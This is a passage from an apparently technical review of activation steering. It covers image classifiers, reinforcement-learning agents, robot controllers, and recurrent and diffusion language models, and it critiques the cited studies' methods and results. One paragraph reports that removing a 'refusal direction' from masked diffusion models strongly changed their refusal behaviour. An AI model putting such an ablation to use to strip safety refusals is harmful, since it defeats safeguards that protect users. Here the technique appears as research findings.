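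| Correction | ResNet18, clean / with box | VGG16, clean / with box | EfficientNet-B0, clean / with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 / 12.1 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Clamp every image | 40.1 / 100.0 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 3.0 |
| Both conditions | 97.6 / 97.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 99.4 / 6.1 |

With the same data and method, and a new vector for each network, reactive clamping almost completely fixed ResNet18 but did not improve the other two networks' accuracy on birds with a box. Better conditions for when to clamp would not have helped those two, because clamping every image also failed.

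### Comparison with retraining

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC with four methods that retrain the network, but did not include Reactive ClArC. They used ResNet-18 networks and nine data settings. Most of the settings were deliberately severe, with 1,000 images for training and validation and a misleading feature that matched the class in up to 98% of the images. The misleading features were background brightness, the opacity of a watermark, the sex of the person whose hair colour the network had to judge, the staining style of a hospital's tissue slides, and the size of ovarian follicles.

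Their version of P-ClArC combines clamping with retraining. After inserting the clamp, they retrained the later layers for up to 100 passes through the data. They kept the earlier layers frozen because retraining them could have moved the misleading feature to a direction the clamp did not cover.

They divided the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the misleading feature was present, and measured accuracy in each. Averaging their results over the nine settings gives:

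| Method | What it does | Mean accuracy over groups (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Retrains all layers with more weight on the groups that do worst | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Clamps, then retrains the later layers | 75.2 | 47.9 |
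| Right Reason ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact vector | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Retrains the last layer with extra generated images that break the false link | 84.1 | 63.4 |

P-ClArC improved the mean accuracy in all nine settings, which neither of the two best methods did. But the comparison was uneven, because Deep Feature Reweighting had only 32 images to retrain on in eight of the settings, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation needed a second network, trained on unbiased data, to judge the generated images in place of a human expert.

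P-ClArC did worst where the misleading feature was a person's sex, raising mean accuracy by only one or two points. Sex affects many visible features, such as hairstyle, make-up and beards, so a single direction may not capture it. The method also depends on knowing which images contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender tried to find these images by grouping heatmaps, but in four of the nine settings the resulting labels were too poor to use.

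Even with correct labels, choosing the layer was partly guesswork, because the rarest groups had only two validation images each. On the follicle images, P-ClArC did slightly better with labels from the heatmaps than with the true labels (78.3% versus 76.6%), which suggests that differences of a few percentage points are noise.

### CONTXT: one recipe for images and text

Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, address a related problem, in which a whole set of images differs from the training data. A network trained on photographs may have to classify cartoons, for example. Their method, CONTXT, computes

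h ← h + α(c − h)

where c is the average activation for a context such as "photographs". A positive α moves the activation towards that context and a negative one moves it away. Rewriting the formula as (1 − α)h + αc shows that this differs from ordinary activation addition. It moves the projection along every direction a fraction α of the way to a fixed value, so it is a partial clamp on all directions at once. At α = 1 every input has the same activation.

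For images, Delanois and colleagues move towards the training context c₁ with strength α₁ and away from the new context c₂ with strength α₂:

h ← (1 − α₁ + α₂)h + α₁c₁ − α₂c₂

If the two strengths are equal, this becomes h + α(c₁ − c₂), which is activation addition using the mean difference between the contexts. The combination worked better than either part alone, possibly because the two effects on h cancel, which preserves differences between images.

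They tested this on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, with newly trained final layers. They trained one network on photographs and tested it on art, cartoons and sketches. They trained another to identify animals in pictures from one wildlife camera and tested it on pictures from others. At the best strengths, accuracy in the new settings rose by 8–10% on average, and by up to 20% for cartoons and 25% for one camera. Accuracy in the original settings did not change. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best strengths using test images. The method also requires knowing which context an image comes from.

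For text, Delanois and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They took c from the last token of a short phrase, such as "be extremely positive", and applied the formula to every token. They asked the models to rephrase 1,000 Yelp reviews without changing their meaning. CONTXT reversed the sentiment of up to 80% of the reviews while keeping much of the wording. Stronger settings reversed the sentiment of nearly all the reviews but produced repetitive or incoherent text.

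Delanois and colleagues compared CONTXT only with the unsteered networks. They did not compare it with other ways of adapting classifiers to new kinds of image, other steering methods for text, or prompting the language models to change the sentiment. They also did not run capability benchmarks. The results therefore show that CONTXT has an effect in image classifiers and language models, but not that it is a good choice for either.

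### What image results predict about text generation

Clamping uses the same algebra in a language model, and a vector that overlaps with useful features does the same harm. The image results therefore support using the conditional rules already described for language models, and counting beforehand how many ordinary tokens a rule would change.

Results from image classifiers are much less useful for predicting how seriously clamping will damage a language model's output. A classifier gives each image one label, so an error affects only that image. A language model reads its own output as it writes, so an early error can affect everything after it. If clamping independently spoiled 1% of tokens, only about 13% of 200-token answers would contain no spoiled token. Real errors are not independent, and a model can sometimes recover from an odd word, but accuracy on single images doesn't measure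 how an error affects later text.

The class condition is also hard to copy in a language model because it needs a finished prediction, and a refusal or a change of persona may become clear only after many tokens. The model would have to generate the answer and then start again, or use a detector run on its activations. Such a detector would be closer to the artifact condition, which helped VGG16 very little.

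Even the method for computing the vector may not transfer. For images, Delanois and colleagues averaged many examples to represent a context, but in Llama 3 averaging produced unpredictable text, so they used a single phrase instead.

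## Steering reinforcement learning agents and robots

When an agent acts in a game or a room, each action changes its next input, just as a language model's output becomes part of its next input. One bad steering intervention can therefore lead to a series of errors. Researchers have tested steering on agents in simple games, where it is easy to see from an agent's route whether the method worked, and more recently on robot controllers.

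### How an agent turns images into actions

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy receives an observation, such as an image of a maze, and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent picks an action according to these probabilities, receives a new observation, and repeats. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely.

Many policies process images with convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The layer's activation is a stack of grids called channels, one per filter, whose positions roughly match positions in the image. An object at the bottom left therefore changes different numbers from the same object at the top right, so a steering direction in such a layer can represent a location as well as a concept.

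### The maze study

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and its input shows the whole maze from above. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. In mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

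About halfway through the network, the activation consists of 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's position.

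They then steered the agent by setting one value in channel 55, at the position of a chosen square, to +5.5. The agent often went to that square as if the cheese were there. This is clamping along a direction with only one non-zero coordinate. They measured success by the geometric mean of the agent's step probabilities along the shortest path to the target. With no cheese present, this averaged 0.647 over all the open squares in 13 × 13 mazes. Setting one value in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 instead raised the average to 0.695.

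The edits clearly gave only partial control. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, and a probability of 0.695 would raise that to 2.6%. The agent could still arrive after a detour. Control was weakest for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the 11 channels do not cover.

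### Two vectors and where they transfer

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by subtracting a "cheese vector" from its activations. They computed the vector with the mouse at the start of a maze, as the activation with the cheese in the image minus the activation with the cheese deleted. Subtracting it at every step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. At the starting square this is trivial, since the subtraction exactly restores the activation without cheese. But it also worked as the mouse moved, when the activations differed from those used to compute the vector.

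They made a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one of which had an extra passage leading higher up on the right. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the top-right corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

Neither vector worked in reverse. Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not keep it away from the corner. Turner, who supervised the study, could not explain this. The result is another reason to test separately whether a vector can induce a behaviour and whether it can suppress it.

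He also varied the strength of the top-right vector in one maze. The effect was minor at a strength of 0.5 and strong at 1. Raising the strength to 5 added little, and at 20 the agent tended to go down or left, away from the corner.

Mini and colleagues judged from inspecting examples that a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The layout of the walls mattered much less. By contrast, the top-right vector often worked in other mazes.

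The spatial layout of the activations probably explains the difference. The 16 × 16 grid covers a game board of 25 × 25 squares, so each grid position is about 1.6 squares wide. The cheese vector changes the activations around one position. If the cheese is several squares away from that position, subtracting the vector leaves the real cheese's signal in place and changes activations where there was no cheese signal to remove. The top-right corner, by contrast, is in the same place in every maze of the same size.

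A failure Turner reports supports this explanation. The game centres small mazes on the board and surrounds them with walls, so the top-right corner of a small maze is near the middle of the image. When he took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the agent went to the middle of the large maze.

Before reusing a vector in an image-based agent, it is worth checking whether the target has a fixed position. If the target moves, one can recompute the vector for each position or, as with channel 55, choose the position by hand. Shifting the whole vector across the grid might also work, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere.

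Recomputing a vector in other networks was easier than reusing one. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the agent, with the cheese confined to a top-right region of between 1 × 1 and 15 × 15 squares. Turner recomputed the cheese vector in the other versions and judged that subtracting it worked in every one that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the 2 × 2 version was ambiguous. In the 6 × 6 version, adding the vector also increased cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes, so whether a vector works in both directions can differ even between closely related networks.

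The maze study relied on deleting an object from an image, but a preference for one route over another has no object to delete. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) adapts the mean difference to this case by running an agent in a grid world with two routes to the goal. It takes the difference between the mean activations from successful runs along the wanted route and those from successful runs along the other, leaving out failed runs. Every step gets the label of its run. This method is easy to copy, but the agent's location also differs between the two groups, so the resulting direction may mix route preference with location.

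### An agent with several goals

In 2026 a researcher looked for separate channels for each goal, similar to the cheese channels, in a network that plays Heist. In this game the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network, which had five convolutional layers, had no separate channels for the different keys. The same channels responded to all three, at different average levels.

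This suggested steering very crudely, by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In a test maze without locks, the unsteered agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 throughout the fourth convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Vectors made by the maze study's method were much less effective.

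The best offset differed in both size and sign between layers of the same network. In the second layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, whereas in the fourth layer reaching the red key required a large subtraction. Steering towards the gem worked best in the first layer, where it succeeded 50% of the time.

The activations over a whole game help explain this. Strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each item. Raising all the values may therefore make an early stage of the game look like a later one, when the blue key is already gone. It is less clear why lowering them would lead the agent to the red key.

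Clamping tested this explanation more cleanly. Setting the activations to zero in some regions of the map removed the negative marks there. The agent then avoided those regions and went to an unclamped one in every trial, even after the keys had changed places. Zero is also a value these activations normally take, so this edit is less likely than a large offset to depend on behaviour that never occurs in ordinary play.

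A positive value at one position attracted the maze agent, while a zero repelled the Heist agent. Anyone clamping activations in a new game therefore has to find out how high, low and zero values affect the agent before choosing one. The Heist results come mostly from one trained network, so they can't show which pattern is more common.

### Changing an agent's plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Two groups studied agents of the same design, whose memory is laid out as a grid that matches the board. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

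Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the 32 numbers that a layer of the memory holds for each square. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. Across the whole board, the predictions form connected routes, which improve if the agent has extra time before its first move.

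To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. At every step they added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels of each type and compared it with random vectors of similar length:

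| Edit | Layer 1, probe / random (%) | Layer 2, probe / random (%) | Layer 3, probe / random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6 / 33.7 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 98.8 / 27.8 |
| Box's route | 56.2 / 31.5 | 72.7 / 30.9 | 80.6 / 4.1 |

The probe vectors clearly did better, but the random ones did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The random vectors' results also varied widely for the agent's route in layer 3, where five sets had a mean success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. A comparison with a single random vector could therefore have greatly understated or overstated the probe vectors' advantage.

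Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more controlled edit and harder levels. If p is the probe's weight vector for the wanted direction, the probe's reading is h·p, and the edit raises it to at least α:

h ← h + p·max(0, α − h·p)/‖p‖²

This is activation capping with a floor on the probe's reading. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero, which is ordinary clamping. They found that just adding p, as Bush and colleagues did, was too imprecise to work on these levels.

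Edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck, which the agent seemed to resist. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. This test is more lenient, and they give no results for random vectors to compare it with.

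Taufeeque and colleagues' edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, even though the probe predicted that direction fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100. Bush and colleagues had success rates above 90%, but their edits covered several squares in levels that offered a second workable route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time in levels where the new direction might have made no sense.

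The agent usually returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. The rest of the memory still held the old plan, and the network kept updating it. Steering a plan may therefore require editing every square that represents it and repeating the edit until the agent commits to the new plan.

### Why robots need feedback

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Many of these models are adapted language models. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion weights and is built on Llama 2. It outputs movements as tokens, so methods for steering language models apply to it quite directly.

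Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, started from an earlier method that clamps selected neurons to a constant value. They chose ten neurons whose outputs favour words such as "up" and "forward". A constant value is a problem because the amount of steering needed changes during the task. A robot putting a mug into a microwave may need to lift it higher at first, but if the steering continues, the mug hits the top of the microwave.

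Clamping uses a kind of feedback, because it reads the activation and corrects it, but it doesn't check what the robot did. The projection can be exactly on target while the arm is far too high. Speed is even harder to control, because OpenVLA processes each image separately and can't compute speed from one image. Closed-loop steering measures the height or speed after each action and uses the error to set the next steering adjustment.

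Babu and colleagues' simpler version uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. If e is the target minus the measured value at step t, the neurons' activation becomes

α(t) = 4e(t) + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + (e(t) − e(t−1))

within limits of 0 and 20. The first term responds to the current error, the second builds up if an error persists, and the third weakens the push when the error is shrinking quickly. If the first three errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the value is 1.95 at the second step and 1.15 at the third, so the push eases off as the arm approaches the target.

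Their other version trains a small second policy for each task, with rewards for both steering and finishing the task. It sets each of the ten neurons separately. They tested both on four groups of simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. Averaging their results over the four groups gives:

| How the neurons are set | Tasks completed, height steering (%) | Mean height (m) | Tasks completed, speed steering (%) | Mean speed (cm/s) |
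|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4 | 0.79 | 71.4 | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8 | 0.79 | 71.6 | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3 | 0.79 | 57.9 | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| PID controller | 71.0 | 0.79 | 72.5 | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9 | 0.79 | 76.1 | 14.2 |

Closed-loop steering avoided the collapse seen at a fixed value of 20, but it barely changed the average height and speed. A fixed value of 5 did about as well as the PID controller. The arm has to stay low and slow while gripping an object, so averages can hide brief changes. But Babu and colleagues also measured time spent high and speed during fast movement, and closed-loop control hardly changed those either. The learned controller may have had a better completion rate simply because it was trained to complete the tasks.

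The results on a second set of simulated tasks, from BridgeData V2, are more convincing, because feedback gave a better trade-off between the steering effect and task completion. The learned controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, and the robot completed 48.9% of the tasks, up from 40% without steering. Fixing the neurons at 20 raised speed further, to 25.2, but cut completion to 14.9%. For height, the learned controller increased the measure of time spent high by 23% and raised completion to 47.6%.

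In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy steers a group of robots without issuing motor commands itself. It edits features inside the robots' existing controller, whose weights stay fixed, and chooses the edits at each step using information such as the robot's state and its neighbours.

### When a robot's activations are steerable

World action models predict future video as well as the robot's actions. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) used steering to make three of these models cope better with a moved camera, a different starting position for the gripper, or noisy images. For noise and camera changes, they subtracted activations for disturbed inputs from those for normal inputs. For the gripper, they subtracted activations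 in failed runs from those in successful runs.

They compared plain addition with a feedback method based on the linear quadratic regulator, a standard way to choose corrections that balance the remaining error against the size of the push. It compresses the activation to 64 dimensions and measures how far its projection z·v is from a target β. The correction is

u = K(β − z·v)v

where the matrix K depends on the layer and comes from a linear approximation of how each layer transforms its input. If K left vectors unchanged, this would be clamping at β. The method steers most strongly early in a sequence of actions. Its feedback runs from layer to layer, as in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, so unlike Babu and colleagues' method it corrects the activations and not the measured movement of the robot.

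Before steering, Hong and colleagues tested how well a flat boundary could separate the two groups of activations after compressing them to three dimensions. The compression matters, because in thousands of dimensions a boundary can separate almost any small set of examples. Two of the models, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, showed clear separation for several disturbances. The third, LingBot-VA, showed little. The average rates of task completion followed the same pattern:

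| Model and disturbance | Unsteered (%) | Addition (%) | Feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
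| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The standard error of each average is about four or five points, so LingBot-VA's three-point gains and DiT4DiT's six-point gain for the gripper could easily be chance. The improvements under noise in the first two models are much too large to be chance. Across models and tasks, gains were larger where separation was better, so the test is an easy check to run before trying to steer a new model.

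However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to LingBot-VA. Hong and colleagues found that a direction from one task worked on only some other tasks, so they grouped tasks with similar activations. The tasks formed no clear groups in LingBot-VA, and they used the groups from Cosmos-Policy instead. LingBot-VA also already handled noise better, which left less room for improvement.

Transfer was uneven even within a group of tasks. In Cosmos-Policy, Hong and colleagues used a camera direction from one task to steer others by feedback. This raised completion from 56.7% to 83.3% on one task, but only from 10% to 13.3% on another. They know of no way to predict which tasks will share a direction without analysing their activations first.

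Plain addition was also very sensitive to strength. For noise in Cosmos-Policy, a strength of 0.1 gave the 67% success rate in the table, 0.05 gave 51%, 0.15 gave 33%, and 0.2 made the robot fail every time. The 67% is probably optimistic because it comes from the best of the strengths tried on those same tasks. The range of strengths that worked also differed between tasks. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.15 left success at 80% on one task but cut it from 77% to 13% on the task that had supplied the direction.

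## Finding the direction again in a different kind of language model

Finding a direction again in a new language model, as Lu and colleagues did for the assistant persona in three models, takes five steps:

1. Run the contrasting examples through the new model in its own chat format, and drop any where it doesn't behave as labelled. A refusal example is useless if the new model complies.
2. Record the activations at every layer and compute a direction for each.
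3. Convert the old layer to a fraction of the new model's depth as a first guess, then test the other layers.
4. Rescale the strength to the new model's activations, and try several multiples of the result.
5. Compare the best setting with no steering and with random vectors of the same length, using prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

A clamp or cap also needs a new threshold, based on projections in the new model.

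### Switching the output language in four families

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tried to change the language in which seven models reply. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families and have 1 to 27 billion weights. He ran at least 10,000 pairs of translated sentences through each model and recorded the last token's activation at each layer. He then used principal component analysis, rather than the mean difference, to find the directions along which activations vary most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. He measured strength in units of the average gap between the languages, so a strength of 1 moves an average English activation to where the average Chinese one lies along that direction.

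He searched the full depth of six models. The table gives the share of all outputs, over every layer and strength tried, that were at least 80% in the target language without heavy repetition:

| Model | English to Chinese (%) | Chinese to English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.9 | 34.5 |
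| Granite 4.1 8B | 11.1 | 46.4 |

A low figure means few settings work, though the best one may still work very well. The four larger models in the table all reached complete control in both directions at some setting. But a search that tried only a few settings for English to Chinese in Qwen 9B could easily have missed the ones that worked.

The best layers to steer depended on the languages as well as the model. In Qwen 2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17–23. English to Spanish worked at layers 5–7 and 17–21, and Spanish to English at layers 12–17. In the small Llama model, the early and middle layers worked for English to Chinese. Across models, strong steering in roughly the last quarter of the layers tended to produce repetitive text, which can still get a perfect score for being in the right language.

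Random vectors were a good control in Qwen 2B. At layer 18, the language direction made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also pushed Chinese replies towards English. Part of the apparent success in steering from Chinese to English may therefore come from a general tendency to fall back on English when the model's activations are disturbed.

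Moderate steering towards Chinese also cut Qwen 2B's accuracy on 200 school science questions from 92.0% to 80.5%, mainly because 13% of its replies contained no valid final answer. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. Asking for Chinese in the prompt gave 85.5% accuracy, but the model reasoned in Chinese only 70.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% under moderate steering.

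In Qwen 2B, the mean difference succeeded about half as often as Srivastav's direction when both changed the activations by the same amount (11.2% versus 24.5% for English to Chinese). If the mean difference has little effect in a new model, another way of extracting the direction is worth trying before concluding that none exists.

### Rescaling the strength

A raw strength can't be copied even between layers of one model, because activations grow longer with depth. Srivastav measures the size of a push relative to the activation as

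ρ = ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖

where h′ is the steered activation, and found that the same multiplier produced very different values of ρ across layers and models.

In an informal experiment, one researcher steered Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models along a direction for safe behaviour, scaling the strength to the length of each model's activations. The strength at each layer was the average activation length on a few prompts divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, each push is 1/64 of the activation's length, or 1.6%, so pushing at 16 layers of a 32-layer model would add up to at most 25%. All four models scored higher for safety at this strength and collapsed when it was tripled.

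The shared collapse point suggests that activation length accounts for much of the difference in usable strength between models. The safety gains are weaker evidence, because the Gemma model already scored 98.9% without steering. The divisor √d is only a convention, based on the typical projection of an activation onto a random direction, and a steering direction is not random.

Steering strength can also be measured relative to the average gap between the two groups of examples. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) kept each mean difference at its original length because vectors of equal length had unequal effects in different models. A multiplier of 1 therefore corresponds to the average gap, much as in Srivastav's study.

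Scaling the push by activation length and scaling it by the gap between groups can give different results. Suppose a push of 2 worked in the old model, where activations had length 10 and the gap was 1.5. In the new model, the length is 300 and the gap is 20. Keeping the push proportional to length gives 60, while keeping it proportional to the gap gives about 27. A sensible search would cover both values. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks, describes a push proportional to the current activation's length, but chooses the multiplier again on development data for each larger model.

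### Recurrent and state-space models

A transformer stores results for every earlier token and looks back at them through attention. Recurrent models such as RWKV, and the closely related state-space models such as Mamba, compress what they have read into a state of fixed size. In simplified form, each new token updates the state by

s ← as + bx

where s is the state, x is the new input, a sets how much of the old state survives, and b sets how much of the input enters. In Mamba, the update also depends on the input.

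These models also have a residual stream, so one can steer either a layer's output or its state. A push to the state carries over to later tokens. If the state keeps a fraction a = 0.9 of its value at each token, a single push of 1 still contributes 0.35 ten tokens later, while a push of 1 at every token builds up towards 10. A strength that works for a single push could therefore be far too large if repeated at every token.

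*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes work from 2019 on steering the state of LSTMs, an earlier recurrent design. The researchers added a learned vector to the model's internal states at every step, choosing the vector to make the model produce a given sentence.

Paulo and colleagues compared recurrent models with transformers in 2024, using two-choice questions about seven behaviours. They found mean-difference vectors in Mamba 2.8B and in BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same text. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and some behaviours barely changed in either. RWKV 7B responded less than Llama 2 7B for some behaviours, but more consistently. The middle layers worked best in all the models. These figures come from the best layer at each strength, which makes steering look more effective in every model.

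Steering the state also worked, but steering both the state and the layer's output had only slightly more effect than steering one of them. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the layer's output already changes the state.

Newer models respond differently to the same kinds of edits. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested whether edits could make models name a chosen concept. Editing the residual stream and the state together raised success from 114 to 333 of 335 trials in Mamba-2, and from 130 to all 621 in Nemotron. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone worked in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both never worked. Even a new version of the same design therefore needs separate tests of editing the stream, the state and both together.

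Many current models are hybrids that mix attention with recurrent layers, including the Qwen 3.5 models in Srivastav's study. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B with one kind of memory deleted at a time. The models lost the language, persona and tone they had been using when the recurrent state was deleted. Deleting the attention memory left these intact but stopped the models from looking up exact facts in the context. The recurrent state is therefore a promising place to steer style or persona in a hybrid. Steering the residual stream can also work, since Srivastav used it to fully control the output language of Qwen 3.5 models.

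Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used steering to improve general performance rather than to change a behaviour. In a Mamba model with 130 million weights, they looked for a layer that seemed to force information through a narrow part of the network, and chose layer 20. They set the layer's components to zero one at a time. They multiplied by 5 the 435 components whose removal did the most damage, and multiplied another 155 by 2. Repeating the search in other models gave an average improvement of 8.27% over seven models and six benchmarks.

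These results warrant caution. The method is not narrowly targeted, since it amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 components. On RULER, a test of handling long texts, the gain was 5.8 percentage points in the smallest Mamba but under 2 points in the versions with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights. Mohan and colleagues also report conflicting results on IFEval, a test of following instructions. They give a gain of 17.5%, but their comparison of layers shows that steering layer 20 left accuracy at its original 72.5%.

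### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions. On each pass it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next pass. Anyone steering it must choose which passes to steer, and whether to steer every position or only the blanks. Each pass computes the activations from scratch using the tokens, so steering doesn't build up in them as it can in a recurrent state. It affects later passes only through the tokens the model keeps.

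Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a refusal direction in three masked diffusion models, including LLaDA-8B. They computed it from a single pass over the prompts. Removing the activations' projection onto it at every layer, position and pass strongly changed refusal behaviour. Early passes and middle-to-late layers mattered most. Directions taken from tokens before the instruction could also work, because every position in these models can attend to later ones. In an ordinary language model, activations at those tokens can't contain any information about the instruction.

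The refusal direction worked across English and Chinese, but the one from LLaDA-8B did not work reliably in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary transformer. Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the two designs represent refusal differently. That may be true, but a direction copied without a map fitted between the two models' activations would probably fail even if both designs represented refusal in the same way.

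Steering early does not suit every diffusion model. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked when topic, sentiment and style formed in four of them. In the small model MDLM, half of the change in topic had occurred after 2% of the passes, and half of the change in sentiment after 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the change in sentiment came in the first eighth of the passes. In Dream-7B, whose developers started from an ordinary language model's weights, all three attributes formed in the last quarter of the passes.

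Zhou and colleagues also recomputed mean-difference vectors in each model. They compared them with steering through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They adjusted the autoencoder's push at each stage to match how quickly the attribute normally forms then. The table shows a classifier's confidence that the attribute was present (in per cent), followed by fluency on a five-point scale, averaged over the three attributes:

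| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Autoencoder features, timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 2.32 | 69.9 / 1.34 | 89.1 / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 2.23 | 97.1 / 2.12 | 89.1 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 3.56 | 52.8 / 3.41 | 84.8 / 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8 / 3.75 | 95.5 / 2.96 | 98.8 / 2.21 |

The mean difference worked well in SEDD and Dream, but it badly damaged fluency in MDLM and was weak in LLaDA, where a prompt did better (63.6%). The features gave more even control, but in Dream they reduced fluency far more than the mean difference did.

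The benefit of timing the steering is less certain. At the same confidence, timed steering gave better text than constant steering in 82.2% of comparisons, but at the same text quality, it gave higher confidence in only 46.7% of them.

The best layer to steer can differ between models with the same number of layers. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered Dream and the ordinary transformer Qwen 2.5 7B with autoencoder features, and gave each layer a combined score for concept gain and fluency. Qwen scored highest at layer 23 (0.15) and fell to −0.02 at layer 27, where Dream scored highest (0.38). They steered all positions in Dream but only the blanks in LLaDA, so their main results can't show which choice is better. Their sample outputs suggest that fewer passes make the steered concept more repetitive, so if the number of passes changes, the steering strength probably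 needs to change too.

In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) moved sentiment steering from LLaDA to Dream by recomputing the vectors from the same product reviews, converting layers 9–24 of 32 to layers 8–21 of 28, and setting the strength for Dream. Steering with the mean difference raised the score for negative sentiment from 0.35 to 0.50 in LLaDA and from 0.30 to 0.44 in Dream. They did not search for the best strength in either model.

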